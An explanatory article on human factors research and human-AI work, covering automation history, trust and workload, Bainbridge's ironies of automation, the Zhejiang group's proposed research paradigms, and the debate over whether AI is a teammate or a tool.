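# Human factors science and work with AI: research paradigms, trust, workload and human control

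## What did human factors research study before AI?

Human factors science is an umbrella term for the disciplines that study how people work with machines and how to design machines and work to suit people. Its older names include ergonomics, human factors engineering and engineering psychology, and many writers treat the first two as synonyms. One branch deals with the body, including posture, lifting and desk height. Another deals with organisations, including shift patterns and crew communication. The branch most relevant to AI deals with perception, memory, attention and decision-making, and much of it developed in aviation.

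### Origins and aims

For much of the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists who studied work took the equipment as given and selected or trained people who could cope with it. The Second World War shifted the emphasis toward designing equipment to suit people. Morris Viteles, who chaired a US committee on aviation psychology, described this shift in his foreword to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, by Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951). He wrote that military needs had brought growing acceptance of the old and neglected principle that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines".

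Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, counts Frederic Bartlett's group at Cambridge among the first to study equipment design by experiment. The group began work on aircraft and armoured vehicles in 1939. Roscoe trained under one of the field's American founders, and his history rests largely on his own memory and on letters from colleagues, so its details deserve some caution. Still, one case he describes clearly shows the new way of thinking. In 1943 the US Army asked Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at the Wright Field air base in Ohio, why the crews of certain fighters and bombers so often pulled up the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the wing flaps. Accident reports had been blaming the pilots, but Chapanis noticed that the two controls sat side by side and were nearly identical. On the C-47 transport, where the controls sat apart and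 worked differently, copilots never made the mistake. Chapanis attributed the mistake to the design of the cockpit. Mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the end of the flap control, and the mistake stopped.

After the war, Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) defined human engineering as the application of human factors to engineering design. They used "human factors" to mean the capabilities and limitations of normal adults, which scientists first had to discover through basic research.

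Human factors research aims to improve safety, performance and workers' well-being, and these aims can conflict. An automatic system may raise output but leave the operator with a job so dull that they stop paying attention, which makes the work less safe. Researchers have often justified concern for well-being by its effect on safety and performance. Fitts and colleagues, for example, wanted the jobs in a future air-traffic system to be interesting in themselves, arguing that efficiency would otherwise fall.

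### Dividing the work between pilot and autopilot

FAA's *Automation* (2003), the US aviation authority's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. An aircraft autopilot, for example, makes the many small corrections needed to hold a steady height and heading, which the pilot would otherwise make by hand. The designer has to decide which other parts of flying to automate.

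The 1951 report on air traffic contains the classic answer, which engineers came to call Fitts's list after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts. It compares people with the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, computation and deduction, and doing many things at once. The work of an autopilot falls among the machines' strengths. In one flight experiment that the report cites, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took about a second and a half after seeing their instruments to begin levelling the aircraft, and an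 autopilot would have started much sooner.

Fitts and colleagues were more cautious about their list than later writers, who often treat it as a recipe for giving each task to whichever side does it better. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and they described some of their own claims as little better than informed opinion. They also sketched four possible roles for people in a future system, which run from most to least automated. In the first, the system would be fully automatic, and people would only build and maintain it. In the second, people would watch an automatic system, ready to take over. In the third, the system would be semi-automatic, and people would routinely perform certain critical functions. In the fourth, people would do most of the critical work, helped by better displays and computers. The report's psychologists distrusted the second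 role because people make poor monitors, and they proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead. They also noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand.

Monitoring machines and stepping in when needed nonetheless became the normal job. In what engineers call supervisory control, a computer runs a process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. A pilot using autopilot, for example, selects an altitude and a heading and then supervises. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes the move from active controller to passive monitor as a potentially problematic design choice, especially where society still holds the monitor responsible for the outcome.

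A choice between "manual" and "automatic" is too coarse for most real equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

- **Information acquisition:** sensors measure the aircraft's height, speed and attitude.
- **Information analysis:** a computer combines the measurements and predicts where the aircraft will be in a minute's time.
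- **Decision and action selection:** the pilot or the computer chooses whether to climb, turn or carry on.
- **Action implementation:** the pilot's hands or the autopilot's motors move the control surfaces.

The level of automation is how much of a stage the machine does without the person. For the decision stage, the scale starts with a computer that offers no help. Higher up, the computer proposes one course of action and waits for approval. Higher still, it acts unless the person objects within a set time, and at the top it acts alone and ignores the person. Automated devices can therefore leave a pilot with quite different work. A device that detects converging traffic and sounds a warning automates the first two stages, so the pilot still decides what to do and flies the aircraft. During cruise, an autopilot does the flying and the pilot chooses the destination.

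Parasuraman and colleagues judged automation designs mainly by their effect on the person, since in their view automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They first asked how a given level of automation affects workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They then considered the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

### Awareness, workload and trust

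Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who distinguished three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot who sees only that the airspeed is falling has reached the first level. Understanding that the autopilot is holding too steep a climb is the second, and foreseeing that the wings will soon lose lift is the third.

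Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Two tasks interfere less when they draw on different mental resources, so a pilot can more easily listen to the radio while watching an instrument than read two displays at once. Too little work is also a problem. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises designers to use enough automation to reduce overload, but not so much that the user becomes bored.

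Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot and leaving it engaged. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still fly by hand because setting it up would take longer than the manoeuvre allows.

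Safety depends on how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how far trust changes when the machine's capability changes, and specificity, which is how far a person distinguishes between its parts, for example trusting the autopilot in the cruise and doubting it during a landing. They describe failures of both kinds. The crew of an Airbus A320 let the autopilot fly the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

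Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine when its warning light comes on, without looking at its gauges, or miss a fault because no light came on.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Researchers already had most of these concepts, or early versions of them, when Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why a well-meant automatic system can make the operator's job harder. The paper dealt mainly with process plants, such as chemical works, and took further examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and operators have to deal with them. Designers also automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that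 few people have thought to support.

The operator still has to monitor the automatic system and, if it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Manual skill decays without use, particularly the fine sense of how far and when to move a control. After months of only monitoring, an experienced operator who could once bring a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, may repeatedly overshoot and correct like a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less loaded than average.

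Knowledge decays in a similar way, because people most easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing now, which takes time to build. Those who controlled a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Over time they built up a set of predictions and decisions that they could not have got from a glance at the dials. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has to act before forming that picture. This is especially difficult in an aircraft, because a pilot has to keep flying, while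 a plant operator can sometimes shut the process down and think.

People also struggle to monitor automatic systems. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone must notice if the alarm fails. Requiring a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot that steers against a slowly growing imbalance keeps the aircraft level, giving the pilot no reason to worry until it reaches the limit of what it can correct. The pilot must then take over an aircraft in serious trouble. Bainbridge advised designing automatic systems so that their failures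 are obvious.

A more serious difficulty, Bainbridge thought, was that nobody can check a computer's decisions one by one as it makes them. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is hard to see on what basis if human judgement was inadequate for the decision in the first place. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She argued that if a person must follow the computer's reasoning, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

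Her remedies included regular spells of manual control during a shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Perhaps the final irony, she wrote, is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training, because daily work provides no practice. She did not oppose automation itself, and reported a study in which an autopilot improved control in a busy simulated cockpit, although pilots did better by hand on a single simple task. She concluded that the old list of what people and machines each do best was no longer sufficient, because it left out how person and computer work together and how the person stays competent.

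The paper is short and draws on scattered studies and experience at particular plants. At one plant, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The paper's argument is about mechanisms, and later experiments on takeover tested it.

### What this research took for granted

This research treated the machine as a tool. For example, the pilot chose the altitude and the autopilot held it. By 2004, Lee and See were describing automation that "goes beyond a simple tool" and people who respond to computers somewhat as they respond to colleagues. An AI system that receives a broad goal and works out the intermediate steps is even less like a tool, because it makes some of the choices that used to define the operator's job.

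Researchers also assumed that the machine did what its designer had specified. Fitts and colleagues wrote that a machine tries only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for. Even the task that Bainbridge called impossible involves a computer that follows rules, though too fast for anyone to check. If an autopilot departs from its specification, engineers can treat that as a fault and look for the cause. Developers of an AI system that learns from data don't write a complete specification of its behaviour. They choose the data and the training method and test the result, but the system's behaviour may surprise them as much as it surprises the operator in a situation that nobody tested.

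The remedies also depended on the machine staying the same after its release. Simulator practice is useful if the simulator matches the aircraft, and a pilot's trust can become well calibrated over years only if the autopilot changes little in that time. With many AI systems, the developer can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the screen, leaving operators with experience of a model they are no longer using.

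## What new research paradigms are proposed for work with AI?

Since about 2020, a group of psychologists at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, has argued that AI systems differ so much from older machines that human factors researchers need new ways to frame their studies. *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science* (Xu, Gao and Ge, 2024) sets out the argument at length.

The paper appeared in Chinese, as *智能时代人因科学研究的新范式取向及重点*, in the journal *Acta Psychologica Sinica*. Xu and colleagues posted a first version online in August 2022 and had revised it eleven times by January 2024. They argue from concepts and worked examples and report no experiment of their own, so the journal's Chinese website, which files the paper under theory and history, describes it better than the English website, which lists it among reports of empirical studies.

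### A name for the field and a loose sense of "paradigm"

Xu and colleagues coined "human factors science" as a single name for ergonomics, human factors engineering, engineering psychology, and two fields that developed with the computer, human-computer interaction and user experience research. In their view, all five study the relation between people and machines, start from people's needs, and aim for systems that are safe, efficient and pleasant to use. The term covers these fields roughly as "cognitive science" covers cognitive psychology.

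They also have a practical reason: many real problems span several fields. When a driver fails to take over from an automated car, for example, the cause may be attention, the display layout or training, and specialists from one field may check only the causes they know how to study. The term, which Xu and colleagues present as an international first, is a label for existing disciplines and adds no theory or method, so the substance of their proposal is in the paradigms.

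Xu and colleagues use "paradigm" to mean the angle and level from which a field does its research, which determine its scope, priorities and methods. Under this definition, a researcher who studies a tired pilot through reaction times and one who uses brain recordings are working in different paradigms. This sense is much weaker than that of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, for whom a paradigm is the body of theory, model problems and standards that a scientific community shares until a crisis leads it to adopt an incompatible one. Paradigms in Xu and colleagues' sense can exist side by side, and the Chinese term includes an extra word, roughly "orientation", which the English translation drops. The researchers also state that their three new paradigms still follow the field's basic one, which treats human thought as information processing. A reader can therefore accept the new proposals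 without believing that the old research failed, and the proposals do not amount to a scientific revolution.

### The seven paradigms

Xu and colleagues list seven paradigms in a table, ordered from the smallest object of study, the brain, to the largest, society. The last three are their own additions.

| Field or framework | Era | What researchers study | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroergonomics | Computer and AI | Brain activity during work and its relation to performance | Brain recordings, brain-computer interfaces |
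| Engineering psychology | Computer | Perception, memory, mental load and other information processing | Reaction times, error rates, ratings by users |
| Early ergonomics and human factors engineering | Mechanical | The different strengths of people and machines | Analysis of physical work and timing, allocation of tasks |
| Human-computer interaction | Computer | A person using a computer as a tool | Research on users' needs, models of interaction, usability tests |
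| Human-AI joint cognitive system | AI | One person and one AI system working as a team | Models of shared situation awareness, trust and decisions; theories of human teamwork |
| Human-AI joint cognitive ecosystem | AI | Many such teams and the links between them | Models of ecosystems, distributed situation awareness, transfer of knowledge between systems |
| Intelligent sociotechnical system | AI | AI systems together with organisations and society | Redesign of work and organisations, methods from the social sciences |

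Fitts's list belongs to early ergonomics, and most of the research on pilots and autopilots belongs to engineering psychology. Specialists in human-computer interaction asked what software users know and expect, and tested prototypes with them. Neuroergonomics arose because the reaction times and questionnaires that psychologists were already using show mental activity only from the outside. Neuroergonomists added EEG, which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and fMRI, which tracks changes in blood flow within the brain.

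The sequence of eras is too neat. In the table, Xu and colleagues describe the mechanical era as adapting people to machines, and credit human-computer interaction with adapting machines to people. But Chapanis was redesigning cockpit controls to suit pilots in 1943, and Viteles argued for the principle in 1951, long before most people had used a computer. The mistake matters little to the new proposals, because Xu and colleagues want to keep all four older paradigms and don't claim that each displaced the one before. They argue that comparing human and machine strengths is still useful with AI, but that the division of work can now change from moment to moment instead of staying as designed.

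In a second table, Xu and colleagues cross the paradigms with six research topics and suggest questions for nearly every combination. One topic is explainable AI, the attempt to make an AI system's outputs understandable to people. A neuroergonomist might study what happens in the brain when someone follows an explanation. An engineering psychologist might apply psychological theories of what makes an explanation good, and a specialist in human-computer interaction might try new visual displays. When several AI systems make connected decisions, researchers have to ask how to explain a result that no single system produced. At the level of society, they ask whether explanations affect public trust and acceptance. A research team can use the paradigms as a checklist to avoid mistaking one angle for the whole subject.

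The agenda is also dated. Its tables include a row for interaction in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting, but none for assistants built on large language models.

### One driver and one car

The new paradigms rest on the claim by Xu and colleagues that an AI system can to some degree perceive, learn and reason, and can complete tasks in situations its designers did not foresee. These researchers conclude that the system is both a tool and a teammate, but others dispute that description.

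Xu and colleagues' smallest new unit of analysis is the human-AI joint cognitive system. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed the idea of a joint cognitive system in a 2005 book, treating a person and a machine as one unit judged by what the two achieve together. Xu and colleagues combine this idea with Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. They criticize established computer models of human-machine interaction, which simulate how a user processes information, for including the machine only as a tool.

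In their own diagram, the person and the AI system have matching structures. Each perceives the state of the surroundings, the task and its partner, interprets what it has perceived, predicts what will happen next, and acts. The consequences feed into the next round of perception. Memory, experience and knowledge shape this process on both sides. New data can change a prediction, while goals and existing predictions guide the search for data that would confirm or correct them.

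In a joint cognitive system, the person and the AI monitor each other. The AI uses sensors to estimate the person's attention, physical condition, intentions and emotions, and may act without waiting for a command, whereas a conventional machine only responds to commands. The person learns through a screen, speech or another channel what the AI has detected and what it will probably do next. Xu and colleagues expect the joint system's performance to depend on how well the person and the AI complement each other as well as on how good each is separately. Researchers who adopt this paradigm therefore study how the AI behaves as a partner, and use theories of human teamwork to model what the two know in common and how they share decisions.

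Xu and colleagues illustrate all three paradigms with a car whose driver shares control with an automated system. The engineering body SAE grades such cars from level 1 to level 5 by how much of the driving the machine does. Xu and colleagues object that this scale presents the machine only as something that assists or replaces the driver. They want designers to ask what information the driver and the car each need about the other.

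If a car designed as half of a joint cognitive system approached roadworks it could not handle, it would first estimate whether the driver was watching the road and what the driver intended to do. It would also display the obstacles it had detected and the movements it predicted, whereas an alarm would only signal the driver to take the wheel. Researchers would then study the conditions under which control can pass safely, how accurately the car recognises the driver's intentions, and whether explanations improve the driver's situation awareness. Xu and colleagues also call for an on-board system that traces faults, so that investigators can tell whether the person or the machine went wrong. They insist that people keep final control, including by remote intervention.

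### Many cars and a control room

Xu and colleagues' next unit of analysis is the human-AI joint cognitive ecosystem, which includes many joint cognitive systems and the connections between them. For driving, it includes each driver and car, the other cars nearby, roadside sensors and signals, and the city's traffic management centre. The safety of a single car depends partly on all of these, so improving that car alone cannot ensure its safety. For example, a car that cooperates perfectly with its own driver may still meet a car from another manufacturer whose software handles the same junction differently.

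Several mechanisms exist only at this level. Cars and roadside equipment can exchange information about what lies ahead. One system can pass what it has learned to others. Systems from different developers, or from places with different rules and customs, need a way to resolve conflicts. Someone also has to decide in advance which person or machine has authority over each decision.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that has gone out of control because of a fault, a hacker or a driver who has lost consciousness. The car's system starts an emergency routine to protect its occupants and the people around it. An operator in the city's traffic centre, or in a control room run by the car's operating company, can then take over the car remotely and direct other automated cars out of its way. The ecosystem thus provides a backup that the car and its driver lack. It also creates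 a new job for the remote operator, who has to understand the state of a car they have not been driving within seconds. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants. Xu and colleagues accept that the design must give everyone involved enough situation awareness, but they don't work out how.

The methods for this paradigm are the least developed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human factors researchers have mostly run experiments on one person with one machine, and that there is no settled methodology for studying an ecosystem. They look to biology for ideas about how populations organise themselves, adapt and evolve together, and to computer science for ways to spread knowledge among many AI systems. They also suggest that an automated traffic system could be built from individual cars upwards, from the traffic authority downwards, or both at once. They think combining the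 two may be the safest and most effective approach, but offer no evidence.

### Organisations, law and the public

The largest of the new units is the intelligent sociotechnical system. A sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, organisation and rules in which it operates. Even well-coordinated traffic, for example, has to run under laws and among people who may not want automated cars. Sociotechnical research goes back to Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth's 1951 study of coal mining, and its central principle is that designers should optimise the social and technical sides together.

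Xu and colleagues keep this principle and think an AI system becomes a member of working teams as well as part of the equipment. In their view, people and AI systems learn from each other, so the behaviour of both keeps changing after installation. The boundary of the system also becomes hard to draw. Older studies could usually treat an organisation as fairly self-contained, but a smart city or a connected traffic network links many organisations. An employer who brings in AI therefore has to redesign jobs, workflows and responsibilities, and consider whether the new arrangement is fair, satisfies employees and lets them keep developing their skills.

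For the shared car, this level includes the manufacturer's expected profit, technical standards, road infrastructure, certification, traffic law, drivers' skills and public trust. Manufacturers, regulators, police and consumers have to work together. Society may also need to agree in advance how to distribute the risk in an unavoidable accident, for instance whether the car should protect its passengers or pedestrians first, a question that no improvement to the dashboard can answer. At this level, Xu and colleagues combine the familiar cycle of building and testing prototypes with methods that engineering psychologists seldom use, such as observing people at their workplace as an anthropologist would and following them over long periods.

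Investigators working at each of the three levels could find a real cause of the same crash at the roadworks. One studying the driver and car would ask whether the car misjudged the driver's attention. One studying the ecosystem would ask why no roadside equipment had warned the car in time. One working at the sociotechnical level would ask who certified the car for that road and what the dealer had taught the driver about its limits.

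### Later models from the Zhejiang group

In *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review nearly a decade of their group's work and fill in parts of the scheme. The joint cognitive system does not specify how two agents reach a shared understanding of their situation. The group's model of agent teaming situation awareness, first posted in 2023, addresses this in two layers.

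The individual layer follows a cycle that the psychologist Ulric Neisser described in the 1970s. A person's mental model guides what they do, their actions affect what they perceive, and what they perceive corrects the model. For example, a driver who expects a lorry to pull out looks in the mirror, sees it slowing, and revises the expectation. Gao and colleagues apply the same cycle to the AI system. The team layer consists of a shared understanding of the task and surroundings, coordinated action, and the outside world on which both agents act. Communication connects the layers. If the car detects the lorry and the driver doesn't, the team has that information only after the car alerts the driver.

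A 2024 thesis from the group used this model to study what gives people a sense of control when they work with an AI system. It identified four components: freedom to act on one's own decisions, competence to control events and teammates, and two sets of strategies, primary and compensatory. Gao and colleagues seem to have swapped the two definitions, since they describe the primary strategies as substitutes for missing control and the compensatory ones as ways to gain it directly.

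Gao and colleagues' model of shared social understanding extends the scheme to conversation and emotion. The person and the machine must reach agreement in each of its three layers. They start with observable facts, such as words, facial expressions and tone of voice. They then infer what lies behind those facts, including motives, social roles and cultural meaning, since a smile can mean different things in different cultures. Finally, each forms its own response, which for the person includes feelings, intentions and expectations. Gao and colleagues assign the AI system a parallel process that generates intentions and emotions, but they do not say what evidence would show that a system has either. They cite no separate publication or test for this model.

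Hierarchical human-centred AI turns the three paradigms into advice for developers. Human-centred AI starts design from human needs and values and keeps people in charge of AI systems. Its usual slogan is "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the system's decisions. Gao and colleagues place this loop inside three wider ones: organisations redesign work and train staff, organisations across the wider ecosystem align their ethical standards, and society sets policy and cultural expectations. The group has also published a design process for developers and a maturity model for organisations.

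### Testable claims and classifications

The joint cognitive system comes closest to a scientific theory because it makes predictions that experiments could contradict. If performance depends on how well person and machine cooperate, and not only on how good each is separately, then equally skilled drivers in equally capable cars should perform differently when an experimenter changes only the information that passes between driver and car. Two-way monitoring also implies that drivers should take over better when the car times its request for help to their condition than when it uses a fixed countdown.

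The group has run one experiment along these lines, in which it showed drivers what an automated car had perceived and what it predicted. Gao and colleagues report that better understanding between driver and car helped drivers adjust their trust to conditions such as traffic density. This result supports the design advice but gives little reason to prefer the new paradigm to an old one, because a researcher who regarded the car as a tool with an informative display would have predicted the same thing. To decide between the paradigms, an experiment would need to measure an outcome for which theories of human teamwork and theories of good displays lead to different predictions.

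The matching structure of person and machine is harder to test. Endsley's levels describe what an operator needs to know, and psychologists can check whether the operator knows it by asking questions. It is much less clear what it would mean for a car's software to perceive a cyclist without understanding the situation. A network trained to steer directly from camera images may not contain separate stages for perception, understanding and prediction. If the matching structure is only a convenient way of drawing the system, it needs no evidence, but then it can't explain why the system behaves as it does. Xu and colleagues leave the study of machines' cognitive abilities, and how they compare with people's, to future research.

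The two larger paradigms are mostly classifications. According to Xu and colleagues, the performance of an ecosystem depends on the best possible collaboration and design across its parts, and the success of a sociotechnical system depends on optimising its subsystems together. Almost any outcome fits these statements, because researchers can judge how well the parts were coordinated from the outcome itself, such as how well traffic flows. To test them, researchers would have to measure coordination separately, before they knew the result, and state how much difference it should make. Hierarchical human-centred AI has the same weakness. A classification can still be useful for showing what researchers neglect. Xu and colleagues note, for instance, that work on the ethics of automated driving has concentrated on the individual car, a gap that a reader would notice with their three levels in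 mind.

Gao and colleagues go further, claiming in their abstract that studies of driving, cockpits and trust have empirically validated the frameworks. But apart from the trust experiment, their account of the driving work is largely a design strategy. Their work on single-pilot airliners produced design principles: designers should respect the limits of the pilot's attention and memory, keep the automation predictable and the pilot in final control, and share responsibility among the pilot, the on-board system and a ground station. These principles may be sensible, but writing them down does not test the framework behind them. Gao and colleagues end the review by calling for large long-term studies and comparisons between cultures to test where the models apply, which suggests that most of the validation is still to come.

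Much of the support they cite also comes from the group itself, whose members wrote or co-wrote 23 of the review's 56 references. This is unsurprising in a review of a team's own programme and doesn't make the work wrong, but it makes the length of the reference list a poor measure of how far other researchers have confirmed the models.

The programme's theoretical position has also shifted. In 2024 Xu and colleagues wrote that the new paradigms still followed the information-processing approach. Two years later, Gao and colleagues wrote that the traditional information-processing view of interaction was no longer adequate, but their replacement model still relied on Endsley's levels. They also describe the person and the AI system as partners of equal cognitive standing, while giving the person leadership and the final decision. These two statements are consistent if "equal" means only that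 both process information, but that is weaker than the word's usual meaning.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have few data that follow the same people over long periods, so they cannot say whether working with AI erodes skills, creates dependence or reduces job satisfaction. A single laboratory session can't reveal the slow decay of skill that Bainbridge described. Gao and colleagues also say that it is unclear how to move from the laboratory to real workplaces, and that most of their methods suit fairly closed settings without sudden emergencies or conflicting goals. They report that almost no research has examined whether the models hold in different cultures.

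The proposed paradigms also lack computational tools. A diagram can show that a driver's attention should affect the timing of a handover, but an engineer needs a quantitative model and data to fit it to work out how many seconds to wait when the driver has just looked away. Gao and colleagues list several problems they have not solved, including how best to transfer control, how trust develops over repeated encounters, and how mental workload is distributed in long-term collaboration.

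### Frameworks from other groups

Schrills and Franke (2026), at the University of Lübeck in Germany, build on earlier automation research in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*. They argue that if a heating system uses a neural network to decide when to switch on, people in the building may find it harder to predict what the heating will do next. Automation researchers already knew about this problem, and an opaque method makes it worse without changing its structure. Schrills and Franke recognise that AI differs from older automation in some respects, but they want to extend decades of findings on complacency, loss of awareness and the division of tasks rather than start again.

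Schrills and Franke's model describes people and machines as control loops. A technician looking after an industrial oven reads the thermometer, compares the reading with a target, adjusts the heat and then reads the thermometer again. An automatic controller does the same. When a person and a machine share a task, both can contribute to each part of the loop, and Schrills and Franke ask three questions about the combination.

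*Input adequacy* concerns whether the human and the AI together have the information they need. In emergency care, an algorithm might predict from health records what resources a patient will require, while the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more. *Reference consonance* concerns whether their aims and methods are compatible. A route planner may trade travel time against tolls, while the driver mainly wants to avoid a frightening mountain road. *Output operativity* concerns the actions through which they affect the task.

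Like the Zhejiang group, Schrills and Franke describe person and machine in a common vocabulary, but they pay more attention to the differences. The machine supplies data, such as sensor readings, while people supply information they have already interpreted. People can also revise their goals, whereas a machine applies goals that came from its training or design. An AI system may also run further loops inside the main one, as when a writing assistant decides how long to search the web before drafting a sentence, so the user may not see much of what shapes the result.

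Schrills and Franke would start a study from a known effect of automation and ask how far it carries over to an AI system, while Xu and colleagues would start from a theory of human teamwork and ask how far it carries over to a team that includes a machine. The Lübeck model is narrower, covering a single shared task, and connects more directly to choices about the interface, but it has no more evidence behind it than the approach of Xu and colleagues. Schrills and Franke present it as a conceptual framework and a design aid, "not as a fully validated predictive theory". They say that nobody yet knows whether their three qualities are independent of each other, how to measure them reliably, or whether they predict behaviour better than established concepts such as trust and workload.

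In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) of Bowling Green State University in Ohio draw on published work from healthcare, journalism, education, business and defence. Unlike Xu and colleagues, who organise the subject by scale, they divide collaboration into four stages over time: allocating the tasks, working together, giving feedback, and adopting the system over the long term. They group the risks into badly calibrated trust, mental burden, unclear accountability, loss of skill, conflicting goals, and anxiety or stress about AI.

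Ahmed and colleagues mainly add an account of how one risk leads to another. If an organisation leaves roles unclear when it allocates tasks, employees may drift into passive monitoring, lose track of the situation and later miss an error. A remedy can also cause harm elsewhere. A hospital might add detailed explanations to an AI system's advice so that doctors can check it, but overloaded doctors may find the explanations an extra burden and accept the advice without checking. Xu and colleagues would place the explanations at the level of the individual doctor and staffing at the level of the hospital, but this classification would not be enough to predict that a change to one would undo the benefit of the other. Ahmed and colleagues offer their scheme as a basis for later empirical work, and this part would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give doctors the same explanations under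 light and heavy workloads, include some wrong advice, and count how often the doctors accept it.

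## Is an AI system a teammate or a tool?

Xu and colleagues claim that a machine can be a teammate, a question human factors researchers were arguing over long before the current wave of AI. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, sorts these researchers into three groups. Some see AI systems as very capable tools, others as members of a team, and the rest avoid both words and study how well people and machines perform together. The argument continues in the field's journals, for instance in the essays collected as *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

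### The case for teammates

The most detailed case for treating AI as a teammate is the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military AI from the body that advises the US government on science. Its committee defines a team as a group whose members have their own roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. The definition doesn't require members to be human. A search dog can be a valuable member of a rescue team because it has its own role, even though it doesn't search the way a person would. A soldier's helmet or map has no role of its own, however heavily the soldier relies on it. The committee suggests that people working with animals may be a better model for human-AI teams than people working with each other, because AI's strengths and weaknesses are so different from a person's.

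Researchers who regard an AI system as a teammate can draw on decades of studies of crews. In those studies, teams performed better when their members held a shared mental model, meaning a compatible and accurate understanding of the task, the equipment and one another's roles. Each member could then anticipate what the others would need. These researchers therefore test whether the AI system offers information before anyone asks and whether it can back up an overloaded colleague.

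The National Academies committee rejects several meanings that opponents read into the word "teammate". A teammate need not have equal authority, and the committee wants a person in charge, partly because people bear legal and moral responsibility and partly because they work better when engaged. It also advises against giving AI systems human-like features. The committee concedes that the AI of 2022 fell well short of what an effective teammate has to do, and offers those requirements as a target for developers.

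The committee's list of research gaps weakens the case for calling AI a teammate. The first gap is that nobody knows whether models of human teams, or of people working with animals, suit teams that include AI. Yet the label's main supposed benefit was that those models carry over. Quandt (2023) objects that the committee treats a team as more than the sum of its members but gives no theory of what a human-AI team requires beyond ordinary interaction. The definition is also broad enough that it seems to include an autopilot, which works with some independence and has a different role from the pilot, while each depends on the other to complete a flight.

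Other researchers define a teammate more strictly. Groom and Nass (2007), whose conditions McCarthy lists, required teammates to trust one another and put the group's needs before their own. A machine without needs can't meet the second condition, however well it performs. McCarthy expects AI systems to overcome their present limits. That is plausible for a skill such as anticipating what a colleague will want, but better performance won't show which definition is right. Experiments can only show whether a particular machine has a particular skill and whether that skill helps.

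### The case for tools

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, thinks the word "teammate" does harm. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book on human-centred AI, he argues that computers are very different from human partners and that users may feel misled when a machine doesn't behave like one. He also thinks the word encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do better, and that it obscures who is responsible. McCarthy quotes Sarkar, who shares this view and points out that nobody speaks of a collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer.

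*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) summarises four other metaphors that Shneiderman offers designers. A supertool extends what its user can do through detailed displays, direct control and reversible actions. The user previews an action, selects and starts it, and then manages it as it runs. A tele-bot is a device that a person operates, often from a distance, such as a surgical robot. An active appliance, such as a dishwasher, carries out a standard task. A control centre lets people supervise complex operations. Shneiderman wants systems to combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control.

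His critics reply that he treats two ideas as one: a machine that works with people as part of a team, and a machine that is as capable as a person. The National Academies defend only the first. McCarthy also reports complaints that the usual examples, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation, are too simple. A photographer can preview a picture before taking it, but someone who asks a software agent to arrange a conference can preview only the first few emails, because later ones will depend on replies that have not yet arrived.

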